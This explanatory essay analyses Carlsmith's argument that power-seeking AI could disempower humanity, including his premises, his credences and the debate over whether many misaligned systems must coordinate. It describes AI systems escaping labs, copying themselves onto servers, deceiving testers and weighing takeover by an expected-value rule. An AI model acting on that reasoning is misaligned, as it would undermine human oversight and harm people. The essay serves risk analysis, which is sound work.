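# How arguments about power-seeking AI get from many misaligned systems to human disempowerment

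## What does the power-seeking argument claim, step by step?

Most writers on the subject loosely define an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures still open to humanity. Extinction is the clearest example. If people survived but permanently lost any say over what happens, that would probably count too, and some researchers think advanced artificial intelligence could lead to this outcome. They worry that people will give flawed goals to systems that can plan, and that these systems will then try to gain and keep power, since power helps with almost any goal.

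Joseph Carlsmith wrote the best-known version of this argument, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), while he was a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. He broke the argument into six premises and gave each a probability, so that anyone who disagreed with the conclusion could point to the premise they rejected.

### The systems and the behaviour

The argument concerns what Carlsmith calls APS systems, which are advanced, planning and strategically aware. "Advanced" means that the system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. "Planning" means that it makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world. "Strategically aware" means that this model can represent, with reasonable accuracy, the effects of gaining or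 keeping power over people and the physical environment. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, is not an APS system because it plans using a model that covers only the board. A program that writes an excellent business plan on request isn't one either if it doesn't use the plan to pursue anything.

The threshold is lower than "human-level AI" or "superintelligence". Carlsmith admits that some systems that meet it may pose little threat alone, or even together.

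An APS system also doesn't have to be a single program. A company might automate its chief executive's planning by linking several narrow models: one proposes plans, another predicts their effect on earnings, a third predicts whether human judges would find them legal and ethical, and a fourth breaks the chosen plan into tasks. The combination pursues the company's earnings, although none of the models does so alone. The number of AI systems is therefore somewhat ambiguous, which matters when later premises add systems together.

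Carlsmith calls an AI system's behaviour misaligned when its designers did not intend it and it comes from a problem with the system's objectives. An AI trader that quietly diverts money is misaligned, while one that loses money because it misjudged a stock is just incompetent. Most misalignment would be harmful without threatening everyone. For example, he imagines a power-grid controller that, in certain storms, sends electricity to only one of the two towns it serves. This would become misaligned power-seeking if the controller hacked into extra computers to serve its favoured town better, or resisted engineers' attempts to take it off the grid. Engineers can usually contain a machine that is merely broken, but a system that is trying to keep its power will work against them.

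A system with a flawed goal might seek power because money, computing capacity and continued existence are useful for a huge range of goals. A planner that understands this has a reason to secure them whatever its final goal is, an idea usually called instrumental convergence. Carlsmith gives a small example from OpenAI, which trained teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek. The agents learned to seize and lock the movable blocks and ramps, although OpenAI rewarded them only for hiding or finding. Carlsmith treats instrumental convergence as an empirical claim that could turn out false, since training might give a system habits of thought that keep it from considering such plans. He also lists this part of the argument among the places where his concepts are most likely to mislead.

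### The six premises

Each premise is about what happens by 2070. The middle column gives Carlsmith's credence, meaning his subjective probability, and the right-hand column gives the product of all the credences up to that row.

| Premise, in plain words | Credence, if all earlier premises are true | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable. | 65% | 65% |
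| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them. | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways once deployed than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy. | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed APS systems do seek power in misaligned ways, collectively causing more than $1 trillion of damage. | 65% | 13.5% |
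| 5. This power-seeking scales, in aggregate, until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered. | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe. | 95% | 5.1% |

The probabilities for the first two premises date from April 2021, when GPT-3 was the obvious example of a powerful language model, and a reader today would probably set them higher. Carlsmith's 20% probability that premise 2 is false covers futures in which specialised or modular software does the valuable work and strategic planners are not very useful.

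Premise 3 makes a fairly demanding comparison. Carlsmith expects it to be very hard to build a system that would never seek power under any physically possible circumstances. But the premise concerns only the circumstances a deployed system will actually meet, and he is much less sure that avoiding power-seeking in those would be so hard. Developers can limit what a system is able to do and where they use it, and training hard against visible power-seeking might help a lot. The premise also requires the unsafe systems to look good enough for someone to want them. This could happen through deception, if a system that cares about being deployed behaves well in tests to pass them. He regards that as possible but quite specific, since it needs a system with the right incentives and testers who fail to catch it. Overconfidence and competition could also lead people to want an unsafe system without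 any deception.

The trillion dollars in premise 4 is roughly six times what Hurricane Katrina cost, and somewhat more than the $770 billion Carlsmith cites for the Chernobyl disaster. If premises 2 and 3 are true, people have strong reasons to deploy systems that are hard to make safe, and he doubts that every developer will hold back. But he also expects "warning shots", failures in weaker systems that people catch and learn from, before anything so expensive happens.

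Premise 5 is the step to human disempowerment. Whether it comes true depends on correction, Carlsmith's word for people noticing and stopping misaligned power-seeking after deployment. Correction can be trivial, as when a laboratory sees a system trying to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts it down, or close to hopeless, as when a system has copied itself onto an unknown number of computers around the world.

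His 40% reflects conflicting considerations about how well people would cope. A trillion dollars of damage is far short of the end of human control, and severe incidents tend to provoke recalls, new laws and sometimes bans. Nuclear accidents helped to shrink the nuclear industry in the United States, arguably too much. But if premise 4 has come true, people have already failed to learn from earlier warnings. They may patch the symptoms, for instance by penalising a system for lying and so teaching it to tell only the lies that people miss. Careful developers may also spend more or accept worse performance to make their systems safe, while careless rivals pull ahead. And if capabilities are rising very fast, there may be little time to fix anything.

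Carlsmith spends the least effort on premise 6, which concerns a loss of human power that nobody chose. He thinks such a loss would very likely destroy most of the future's potential value. He allows that people might one day choose to share power with AI systems, and that they might be right to.

### How the numbers combine

Every credence in the table is conditional: it is the probability of that premise supposing all the earlier ones have come true. The chance that all six hold is then

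P(1 and 2 and … and 6) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1, 2) × … × P(6 | 1 to 5),

where the vertical bar means "given". With Carlsmith's numbers this is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 5%.

Carlsmith's 40% for the disempowerment step applies only to the 13.5% of futures in which APS systems exist, people want them, safe ones are much harder to build, and the unsafe ones have already done a trillion dollars of damage. It is not his estimate of the overall chance that humanity loses control. The estimates are conditional because the premises are related. A world bad enough to make premise 4 true is also one in which premise 5 is more likely, so someone who estimated each premise as though it were unrelated to the others and then multiplied would usually get too low an answer.

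Carlsmith knew that the method has weaknesses. When judging a later premise, people struggle to fully imagine that the earlier ones have come true. They also hesitate to assign very high probabilities, so splitting an argument into more premises tends to lower the total. As a check, he compressed the six premises into three, with credences of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%, though he conceded that he was by then used to thinking in terms of the original six. The premises also leave out some catastrophes, such as those caused by a developer releasing a dangerous system by accident, and for these he would add a percentage point or two. When he tried low and high values for every premise, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%. The 5% is therefore one person's judgement in 2021, which he himself considered shaky.

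Carlsmith soon decided that his 5% estimate was too low, and in a note dated May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%. Carlsmith (2023), in *Predictable updating about AI risk*, explained part of the error. If the chance of APS systems by 2070 is 65% and the chance of catastrophe is 5%, then the chance of catastrophe given that such systems exist is only about 8%. He had in effect predicted that, when he saw machines better than people at science, strategy and persuasion, he would be about 92% sure that they would not cause a catastrophe. When he pictured that moment, he expected to be much more frightened. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, again gave a "double-digit" probability that AI would destroy humanity's future.

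Carlsmith did not publish new credences for the separate premises with the May 2022 revision, so it is unclear how far his view of the disempowerment step changed, if at all. The total would rise to about 10% if he raised premise 5 from 40% to 80% and left the rest alone, if he doubled only premise 3, or if he raised the first five premises slightly, to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46%. The first change would mean he had become much less confident in correction, while the second would leave his view of correction unchanged. The original 40% is still the only estimate of his own that he has published for this step in the six-premise argument, although Good Judgment, a forecasting company, has since collected other people's estimates, as he reports in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*.

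### From one system to many

The number of AI systems involved changes over the course of the argument. Premise 3 compares two engineering problems and could be true even if only one AI system existed. Premise 4 is about the damage that "some deployed APS systems" do collectively. A single system that caused all the damage would satisfy it, as would a thousand unconnected systems that each caused slightly more than a billion dollars' worth. Premise 5 is about humanity as a whole and considers the power-seeking "in aggregate", so the effects of many systems can count together.

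Adding systems makes premise 4 easier to satisfy. Carlsmith notes that as more organisations become able to build APS systems, it becomes more likely that at least one will be reckless or mistaken. If, for illustration, fifty developers each run an independent 1% risk of releasing a system that goes badly wrong, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%. Independence is a strong assumption, however, because, as Carlsmith notes, the safety of different systems can be correlated even when their makers have no contact, since they all face the same technical problem. If the fifty risks were perfectly correlated, the chance of any failure would be 1%, but a failure would involve all fifty systems.

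Neither figure helps much in judging premise 5. If one system goes rogue and forty-nine stay sound, the failure may be very damaging, but the world may be well placed to recover. Fifty rogue systems would be a more serious problem, but how serious depends on how they then act toward people and one another.

Earlier discussions of AI risk often had a single machine in mind. Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* popularized a scenario in which one system pulls far ahead of everything else and comes to dominate the world. Such a world is called unipolar, while a multipolar world contains several AI systems or other actors of comparable power. Carlsmith wrote the six premises to cover both. He does not assume that AI progress will be sudden, that one project will end up far ahead of the rest, or that a system will repeatedly improve itself, though he thinks any of these would affect the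 danger.

The industry has since become what looks like a more multipolar one than the older picture assumed. Several companies sell competing models, and each runs many copies of its own at once. Carlsmith announced in November 2025 that he was joining one of them, Anthropic, to help design the character of its Claude models. He wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that the company was not immune to the race dynamics affecting the others. One company could still pull far ahead, but for now a misaligned system would exist alongside many others, including copies of itself and models trained by other firms.

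Carlsmith thinks the means of gaining power, such as hacking, money, persuasion and control of automated factories, would matter in roughly similar ways in unipolar and multipolar worlds, though competition and cooperation would be more complicated in a multipolar one. The disempowerment step in a unipolar world depends on whether one system can overpower everybody else, while in a multipolar world it also depends on how the systems treat each other. He gives a single figure, 40%, for both.

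## What does "in aggregate" mean, and does it assume that the AIs act together?

The words "in aggregate" in Carlsmith's disempowerment step mean that the effects of many systems count together, but they leave open which systems end up with the power, and whether those systems help or fight one another along the way. Three rather different futures would satisfy the step:

- In a single-winner future, one system takes nearly all the power, both from people and from any rival systems.
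- In a coalition future, several systems work together to take it.
- In a many-takers future, a number of systems each take some power for their own purposes, and what remains for people is negligible.

The many-takers future is the easiest to overlook, because nobody in it wins. Suppose someone could measure power as shares of a whole, rolling money, computing capacity, weapons and political influence into one number. Five rival AI systems, built by different companies and pursuing different goals, hold a fifth each. None of them can give orders to the other four. They may never have exchanged a message, let alone agreed on anything. But people hold nothing:

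H = 1 − (a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + a₄ + a₅) = 1 − 5 × 0.2 = 0,

where H is the human share and each a is the share of one system. If one system then seizes half of a rival's holding, the shares become 30%, 10%, 20%, 20% and 20%, and H is still zero. Fighting among the systems helps people only if some of the power at stake comes back to them.

Real power isn't a fixed stock like this, and people could grow richer in absolute terms while their share shrank. It is also unclear how small H has to be. If each of the five systems held 15%, people would keep 25%, and most readers would probably say that the step had not come true. Carlsmith briefly discusses such compromises and thinks they are easiest to imagine in multipolar worlds, where people might be unable to remove a misaligned system, or unwilling to because, for example, deleting every copy would mean shutting down the internet. But he doubts that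 such an arrangement would be stable, because a system with long-term goals that has already taken power against people's wishes would have reasons to take more.

The number of systems also depends on how one counts copies. In *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (2024), Carlsmith treats a set of copies as one agent if they share a lineage and work toward the same outcome in the world. By this rule, a thousand copies of a model that all want the same outcome are one agent, but a thousand copies that each want their own instance to survive are a thousand agents. In his 2025 essay *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?*, he suggests the simpler rule of counting every running copy separately. The same takeover by a thousand like-minded copies would therefore be the work of one agent under the 2024 rule and of a coalition under the 2025 rule.

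Whether the AIs share a goal matters to whether the step assumes coordination. Copies that share a goal have an obvious reason to work together, and few people would dispute that they might. Carlsmith and his reviewers argued about systems with different goals, probably from different developers.

### One ruler or many

In "Competition for power", section 6.3 of his 2021 report, Carlsmith begins by observing that misaligned systems would be competing with humans and, he adds in brackets, with each other. He considers the older picture of a single dominant agent too narrow, because he cares about whether people lose their power, however many systems take it.

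He compares this to the position of chimpanzees. No single human or human institution rules the world, but chimpanzees still have almost no say in what happens to them. People did not need to act together to bring this about. Loggers, farmers and miners cleared forests for their own reasons, often while competing with each other, and the chimpanzees lost their habitat.

The comparison with humans and chimpanzees is a good argument against the idea that a weaker group is safe as long as the stronger group is divided. It is weaker evidence that the stronger group doesn't need to cooperate at all. Loggers and miners work for companies, trade in markets and rely on states, and Carlsmith remarks in a footnote that the most powerful human actors have always been groups. But humans never needed an agreement *against* chimpanzees. AI systems might likewise cooperate a great deal on ordinary business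 and disempower people without any of the systems planning it.

Carlsmith points out other weaknesses in the chimpanzee analogy. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled the fate of mice, so greater intelligence isn't enough by itself. Chimpanzees also did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people will control much of how AI systems come to exist. Both points affect how likely the disempowerment step is, but they don't suggest that AIs would have to form an alliance to disempower humans.

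He goes on to name two conditions that would together make the human position, in his word, "tenuous":

- Basically all of the most capable APS systems are seeking power in misaligned ways, for instance because nobody has found a way to prevent this that scales and stays competitive.
- These systems drive and control most of the world's scientific, technological and economic growth.

Neither condition includes an agreement between systems. A shared technical failure could produce the first, and ordinary commerce could do much to produce the second, as companies give more work to whatever does it best. The important word is probably "control". A company might let AI systems run its laboratories and factories while its managers could still shut them down. The systems would then be driving growth without controlling it. Carlsmith doesn't say how they would go from driving growth to controlling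 it, and much of the disagreement about this step is over how easily that could happen.

Section 6.3 also includes reasons to expect power-seeking to fail. Whether an attempt succeeds depends on the strength of the opposition as well as the system's own ability, and Carlsmith expects future defences to be much better than those of 2021, partly because people will have other AI tools to help them. A misaligned system might also have to contend, or perhaps cooperate, with other misaligned systems that have different aims. Carlsmith also warns against treating "better than human" as if it meant "able to do anything physically possible".

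He then lists eleven factors that could help or limit a system seeking power, among them secrecy, computing capacity and the ability to threaten destruction. Coordination is the tenth. He suggests that copies of a system might share information and act together much better than human groups do. He adds that "we can even imagine" systems with fairly different objectives coordinating against people, and he thinks coordination could be a substantial advantage. But a system could use most of the other factors without help from another AI, and he never makes coordination a condition of success.

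His claim that these factors matter in roughly similar ways in unipolar and multipolar worlds seems right for some of them, such as stolen money, which is useful to a system whether or not it has rivals. The claim is more doubtful for others. Secrecy is harder to keep if a rival AI can spot a hidden operation and has a reason to report it. Computing capacity is harder to get when other systems want the same chips. A threat of destruction may work on people but not on a rival that can strike back or has backups the attacker can't reach.

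Carlsmith may well accept all of this. He claims that the relevant means of gaining power would be "roughly similar" in both kinds of world, which is a fair description. He doesn't make the much stronger claim that attempts to use them are equally likely to succeed in both, although giving the disempowerment step a single probability might suggest it.

### Does it take a conspiracy?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom Open Philanthropy invited to review the draft, thought that the step did depend on the systems acting together. In *Alignment report reviewer questions* (2021), he argued that the catastrophic scenarios rest on much more specific assumptions than Carlsmith had acknowledged. Either many AI systems would have to deceive people in a correlated way over a long period, or one system would have to gain ability so fast that it left everyone else behind (a "foom"). Otherwise, he expected an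 ordinary multipolar world, where competition keeps dangerous agents in check.

In his replies, written in the same document, Carlsmith first separated two claims that he thought Aschenbrenner had conflated. The first is that a single misaligned system will be so much more capable than everyone else that it takes over the world. The second is that misaligned systems in general will outclass people, even if people use whatever tools they can control and cooperate as well as they realistically would. He expects the second to happen unless someone finds a way to align APS systems that keeps working as they grow more capable and doesn't reduce their performance too much. People would then lose power to some set of systems, which might keep competing with one another indefinitely. Carlsmith says that this general outclassing is his main concern, and that it requires neither a foom nor a single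 dominant system.

Carlsmith illustrates the idea with a toy example in which several very powerful AI systems dominate the world, each trying to maximise clicks on a different website. The systems are close enough in strength to hold each other in check, but people and the institutions that serve them can no longer compete with any of them. He specifies that the systems are unconscious, presumably so that their own enjoyment can't count in the outcome's favour. He expects that people in such a world would have lost their power, and that a future organised around clicks would be bad by human standards.

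In this example the AI systems do restrain one another, as Aschenbrenner hoped. One website's system can't crush another's. But the balance is between the systems and doesn't include people.

However, Carlsmith assumes the human loss in this example by stipulating that people can no longer compete. He shows that rivalry among AIs is compatible with human disempowerment, which is enough to answer someone who thinks a multipolar world must be safe, but he doesn't show that such a world is likely to end up this way. He more or less grants this in his reply, where he says that he and Aschenbrenner probably disagree about how strongly a multipolar world with advanced AI supports the conclusion that people stay competitive.

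Carlsmith thinks people could stay competitive by building aligned APS systems that can match the misaligned ones, which he believes would be excellent but might be too difficult. Without such systems, they could still rely on narrower AI tools, control over computing capacity, existing military advantages, or useful work from misaligned systems that they manage to control. He considers this second approach a temporary fix at best if capabilities keep rising, and he suspects that Aschenbrenner has more faith in it than he does.

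Coordination comes up directly in the exchange about deception. Aschenbrenner found it imaginable but implausible that one deceptive system would fool everybody for a decade and then reveal its true aims. The system would have to behave well in every test and through years of use, and end up in charge of all the major militaries, including those of countries hostile to its makers. He could also imagine people gradually giving control to many different AIs. For that to end in disempowerment, he wrote, the systems would all have to fail in a very correlated way and collaborate "from the beginning" to deceive people. He thought this would be especially hard, since there would be many chances for one system to give itself away early or betray the others. The United States and China would also build military AIs specifically to fight each other, and only an extreme failure would make those systems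 collaborate instead.

Carlsmith answered that Aschenbrenner had combined three different things.

Correlated misalignment means that many systems have problematic aims for a shared reason. Carlsmith finds this very plausible, because if nobody knows how to align an APS system, everyone who builds one will build a misaligned one. It could also happen if the known alignment methods work only on weaker systems or put the developers who use them at a competitive disadvantage.

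Correlated deception means that many systems hide their goals during the same period. If misalignment is widespread, Carlsmith expects a lot of correlated deception too, since a system with long-term goals usually has a reason to hide them from people who would shut it down. But each system could decide to do this independently, and he doesn't expect them to have organised it from the beginning.

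Active collaboration means that the systems knowingly work together, on deception or anything else. Carlsmith thinks this is possible but tells Aschenbrenner that he is not assuming it.

Tax evasion shows how many people can cause a large combined loss without acting together. Suppose a country's tax office has no good way of checking cash income. Every shopkeeper has the same opportunity, and many of them hide some of their takings in the same year without discussing it. The treasury loses as much money as it would to a conspiracy of the same size. Shopkeepers who agreed to keep matching false accounts would be collaborating, and in one respect they would be easier to catch, since a single informer could expose them all.

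Aschenbrenner's point about betrayal applies mainly to something like the ring, because systems that never had a common plan can't reveal one. One AI might still expose another that it had caught lying. Carlsmith thinks people should try to reward this, though he considers it another temporary fix. He also takes little comfort from systems giving themselves away early, because he doubts that warnings would lead people to solve the underlying problem.

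The probability of disempowerment depends heavily on whether the AIs must collaborate, because each extra requirement can only lower it. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 60% chance of widespread misalignment, a 50% chance of widespread deception if that happens, and a 20% chance that the deceptive systems also collaborate. The chance of the first two is 0.6 × 0.5, or 30%. The chance of all three is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 6%. People might still keep power in any of these futures, so none of these figures is a probability of disempowerment. But someone who thinks collaboration is necessary will consider disempowerment much less likely than someone who doesn't. This probably explains some of the gap between Aschenbrenner's 20% for the disempowerment step and Carlsmith's 40%.

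Carlsmith raised another point that weakens the case for a conspiracy. He suspected that Aschenbrenner was assuming people would reverse every seizure of power short of a complete takeover, which Carlsmith himself did not assume. If an AI copies itself onto the internet and starts quietly making money, or persuades a company to do what it wants, people may never fully undo it, and it may become one more problem the world lives with. Several such losses could add up even if each was modest and unrelated to the others.

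He was also unsure how much disempowerment would depend on deception. In his report, he imagines genetically engineered chimpanzees that are cleverer than humans and care mainly about food and entertainment. They can design vaccines, win elections for their clients and plan military campaigns. Some people would want to use them despite knowing that the chimpanzees would seize power given a good enough chance, and anyone who refused would lose ground to those who accepted. The chimpanzees might therefore gain a great deal of influence without deceiving anyone.

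Carlsmith seems to have the stronger argument here. Aschenbrenner gives good reasons to think a worldwide conspiracy of AIs is unlikely, but he doesn't show that disempowerment requires one. His argument still bears on how likely disempowerment is, because systems acting separately will probably act at different times and with different levels of skill, which gives people more chances to notice. Carlsmith ends with a similar concession. In multipolar worlds where AI progress is not too fast, he expects complicated trading and bargaining between people and misaligned systems that are not yet overwhelmingly powerful, rather than a single "AI bloc" united against humanity, and he calls this a source of comfort. His estimate therefore presumably depends at least somewhat on whether the AIs join forces.

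### All at once or piece by piece

In his answers to Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions*, AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel wrote that he was unsure what "permanent disempowerment" would look like outside the most dramatic cases. He thought human extinction clearly counted, as did a purely AI-run government that imprisons or persecutes people. He was less sure about the world of Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, in which computer emulations of human brains run the economy.

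Carlsmith replied that the dramatic cases were close to what he mostly had in mind, and that he would also include futures in which people are not persecuted but lack the resources or opportunities to pursue their ends. He roughly defined disempowerment as humans having very little "resource-weighted influence" over the future, compared with what would have been possible. This definition fits the five-system example well because it depends on how much people can affect the future, regardless of whether one system or fifty have crowded them out.

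Carlsmith found Hanson's world harder to classify. The answer depends partly on whether an emulated human counts as a human, and partly on whether people meant to hand over power. He describes an edge case in which the transition happens through a long series of voluntary, mutually beneficial trades, but most people wouldn't have wanted the result if they had thought it through.

That edge case could matter in many-takers futures. Carlsmith notes that a misaligned system might gain power largely by peaceful means, such as selling valuable goods and services. If many systems do this at once, each sale may look reasonable to the people involved, and governments may see no single act to forbid. It is then hard to say when the loss of power stopped being voluntary.

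Garfinkel also suggested that power-seeking might emerge only when many specialised systems interact, with none of them seeking power individually. He tentatively said he would be more optimistic in that case, since keeping people involved at the right points might help more, and Carlsmith agreed. This case resembles the automated chief executive, whose parts together count as one APS system. It differs from the case of the five rivals, each of which seeks power for itself.

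Garfinkel's most useful question was whether disempowerment could be extremely spread out over time, with one set of systems removing a "unit" of human agency one year and a different set removing another the next, or whether he should imagine a more sudden change triggered by some particular disaster. He thought the answer would affect how well people could correct course, and he couldn't tell how much weight Carlsmith gave to each possibility.

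Carlsmith admitted that he would like to be clearer about this himself. He thinks piecemeal disempowerment can happen, but if it happens slowly, he is more optimistic that people will notice and organise to stop it. He said that he tends to put the most weight on two scenarios:

- A particular subset of AI systems gets nearly all the power by gaining something like a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to take control of the world.
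- Within a fairly short period, perhaps less than five years, misaligned systems all over the world gain power in different ways. There is no coordinated rebellion and no one disaster. Instead, incentives, human disadvantages and people's failures to work together all push in the same direction.

In the five-year scenario, many AI systems take power, and Carlsmith explicitly describes the scenario as uncoordinated. This is probably the clearest evidence that he did not think of the disempowerment step as an AI uprising with a common plan. He also considers the scenario important enough to name alongside a decisive strategic advantage.

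Invented numbers can illustrate why he chose a short period. Suppose misaligned systems take 25 percentage points of the world's power each year while people win back 5. People would go from holding all the power to holding none in five years. If the systems instead took 5 points a year and people still won back 5, people would lose nothing overall. More time also lets people improve their methods of recovery. This assumes that people keep trying to win power back and don't come to depend on the systems so heavily that they no longer want to.

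In *On first critical tries in AI alignment*, Carlsmith drew these distinctions more sharply, describing four kinds of decisive strategic advantage that AI agents might have over humanity.

| Kind of advantage | What it means | Must the agents work together? | What has to happen for people to lose power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One agent could take over without help from other AI agents. | No | That agent tries. |
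| Coordination | A set of agents could take over if they coordinated, and they are able to. | Yes | All of them try, and they coordinate. |
| Short-term correlation | People would lose power if a set of agents all sought it within a fairly short period. | No | All of them choose to seek power during that period. |
| Long-term correlation | People would lose power if a set of agents all sought it over a fairly long period. | No | All of them choose to seek power during that period, and people fail to correct the earlier attempts. |

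A unilateral advantage leads to a single winner, and a coordination advantage leads to a coalition. Both kinds of correlation lead to many AIs taking power. Carlsmith acknowledges in a footnote that he is stretching the word "strategic" here, since agents that aren't coordinating may not be carrying out any shared strategy.

In his example, Agent A escapes from an AI laboratory and starts copying itself onto server farms in one country. Later, Agent B does something similar in another country, without any contact with A and perhaps without knowing that A has escaped. If B escapes six months after A, people may have dealt with A by then, but if the gap is only a few days, they have two emergencies at once. If such escapes happen often enough and people can't contain them, people could eventually lose power entirely, even though the agents are not working together and may be fighting each other.

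Carlsmith says the line between separate and joint action starts to blur when one AI openly rebels and others join in, hoping to be on the winning side, even though they had no earlier contact. In the 2025 essay, he counts systems as coordinating if they work together by anticipating each other's behaviour, even without explicit communication. That definition classes more takeovers as coordinated than one that requires messages or agreements.

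### Does the 40% lean on coordination?

The disempowerment step as written does not assume that the AI systems act together. Carlsmith's chimpanzee comparison, his click-maximising systems and his five-year scenario all describe people losing power to agents with no common plan. He also told Aschenbrenner outright that he wasn't assuming collaboration.

It is harder to tell whether his 40% estimate depends on the AIs coordinating. The reasons he gives alongside it are about how well people would cope. He doesn't mention an alliance between AIs, and all of his reasons would apply without one.

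However, in one of the two scenarios Carlsmith gave most weight, a "subset" of the systems wins, and that subset could be one system or several. A single system wouldn't need to coordinate with other agents, but several systems with different goals would probably have to work together, or at least avoid fighting each other until people had lost. Carlsmith doesn't say whether he meant one system or several, and he gives no separate probability for either scenario.

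His published 40% could be divided among the three futures in different ways. It might be 25 percentage points for a single winner, 5 for a coalition and 10 for many takers, or it might equally be 5, 25 and 10. Suppose we then learned that AI systems with different goals never collaborate. If people kept their power in all the futures that would otherwise have had a coalition, the estimate would fall to 35% on the first division and 15% on the second. It would fall less if some of those futures had many takers instead.

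Some evidence supports a division closer to the first. Carlsmith told Aschenbrenner that he considered a unipolar outcome plausible, because whoever had a realistic lead in advanced AI, possibly a misaligned system itself, might be able to turn it into a decisive strategic advantage. He also said that he didn't generally expect a united AI bloc, but he limited that remark to multipolar worlds with slower progress and to systems that are not yet extremely powerful. In the 2024 essay, he thinks it would be difficult to stop highly superintelligent agents from coordinating if they wanted to, especially where people can't understand what the agents are doing. So coalitions probably don't account for most of his 40%, but their share may not be trivial.

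Even if the AIs don't need to coordinate, other parts of the scenario still need explaining. In the 2025 essay, Carlsmith points out that any threat involving several systems requires an explanation of why all the relevant ones are misaligned, whereas a takeover by one system requires only one failure. For a coalition, one must also explain how the systems can coordinate, why it is in their interests when they would have to divide the gains, and why they don't strike a deal with people instead. For systems acting separately, one must explain why enough of them turn against people within the same period. The shared technical failure that Carlsmith described to Aschenbrenner could explain why they are all misaligned, but not, by itself, why they all act at about the same time.

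The 40% may lean more heavily on something else, which is the idea that taking power would be easy. Carlsmith argued in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* that classic analyses of AI risk rely a great deal on AIs being able to take over the world very easily and in many different ways. The 2025 essay explains why this matters. He asks the reader to think of an employee who is considering hacking into her company's payment system. She will weigh what she could steal, how likely she is to succeed, what happens if she gets caught, how she feels about stealing, and how content she is with her job. A misaligned AI faces a similar choice. Leaving aside any reluctance about the methods, it should seek power if

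p × S + (1 − p) × F > N,

where p is its chance of success, S is the value it places on success, F is the value of failure, and N is the value of continuing to behave. With illustrative values of S = 100, F = −100 and N = 50, seeking power is worthwhile only if p is above 75%. A system that is 99% sure of success should go ahead, since the left-hand side comes to 98. A system with a 60% chance should not, since it comes to only 20.

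If one system can take over almost at will, even a slight preference for more power may be enough to make it try. When several systems of comparable strength are watching one another and people still have some defences, each system has to decide whether trying to take over is worth the risk. Carlsmith says that work on AI risk has tended to neglect this question, and in a footnote he describes his own 2021 report as "somewhat guilty" of this.

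That admission matters most for futures in which many systems take power. The disempowerment step assumes that some systems have already sought power and done a trillion dollars of damage, so the incentives must have been strong enough for them. But many systems can leave people with no power only if enough others also decide that seeking it is worth the risk. They might, if each could easily break away without help, and Carlsmith notes that the simple argument would then work as well for a whole set of systems as for one. If breaking away is risky, his 2021 reasons give less support to the 40% in a world of evenly matched rivals than in a world with one system far ahead.

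## How do other versions of the argument treat many systems?

In the body of his 2021 report, Carlsmith states the premise that misaligned power-seeking will "scale (in aggregate)" until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost its power. In the abstract, he omits "in aggregate" and writes only that "this problem will scale" to humanity's full disempowerment. Most later versions of the argument are closer to the abstract, which more people have presumably read than the premise.

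A reader who thinks the step is about one runaway machine, or about an alliance of machines, is estimating the probability of a narrower event than Carlsmith was.

### What the short wording leaves out

Carlsmith later cut the report to less than half its length for a chapter called "Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI" in *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), edited by Hilary Greaves, Jacob Barrett and David Thorstad. Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) criticises the argument and reproduces the chapter's premises in Carlsmith's wording, except that it adds labels and drops the condition that all the earlier premises are true. One premise is that some of the misaligned systems will seek power over people, with serious consequences. The next is that "this problem will scale to the full disempowerment of humanity".

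In the long version of the first of these, the systems "collectively" cause more than a trillion dollars of damage. The short version omits both the figure and the word "collectively". The chapter's premises therefore contain neither of the phrases indicating that the effects of different systems should be added up.

"This problem" refers back to "systems", which is plural, so the premise doesn't require a single machine. But "scale" is ambiguous. It could mean that one system's power-seeking grows, from hacking a bank to running the world, or that power-seeking appears in more and more places. "In aggregate" makes it clear that the second meaning counts too.

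Let a₁, …, aₙ be the shares of the world's power that n misaligned systems hold. The one-system version of the step comes true when the largest share, max(a₁, …, aₙ), is close to 1, and the aggregate version comes true when the sum a₁ + … + aₙ is close to 1. The largest share can't exceed the sum, so any future that satisfies the one-system version also satisfies the aggregate version. But a future can satisfy the aggregate version alone, as in the earlier example of five rivals with a fifth each, where the largest share is 0.2 and the shares sum to 1.

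People could therefore agree about how likely each outcome is and still report different probabilities for this step. Suppose they all think there is a 15% chance that one system takes over, a 5% chance that a coalition does, and a 10% chance that many systems take power separately. Someone who thinks the step is about one system will answer 15%, someone who also counts coalitions will answer 20%, and someone who reads it as Carlsmith intended will answer 30%.

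The shorter wording probably doesn't mean Carlsmith changed his mind. He used both wordings in the 2021 report, evidently for the same claim, and Thorstad describes the 2021 premises as a slightly expanded version of the later ones. The chapter's conclusion, which Carlsmith quotes in *Shorter version of report on existential risk*, also points to many systems. He compares building AI to building a "second advanced species", and he expects many actors, some much less responsible than others, to have strong incentives to deploy powerful agents. The members of a species don't need a common plan to displace another species. But a reader who hasn't seen Carlsmith's exchange with Aschenbrenner might well imagine all the AIs on one side.

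Other summaries also leave the role of multiple systems unclear. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, wrote in his Alignment Newsletter summary of the report that misaligned systems would increase their power, "which will eventually disempower humans". He adds that people seem to need comparable or greater power than such systems to correct them. It is unclear whether he means the power of each system or of all of them combined. If humanity and five AI systems each held a sixth of the world's power, people could match any one system but would be much weaker than all five together. Their prospects would depend on whether the other four helped the system that people were trying to shut down, ignored the fight, or took advantage of it.

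### Multi-agent risk as a separate category

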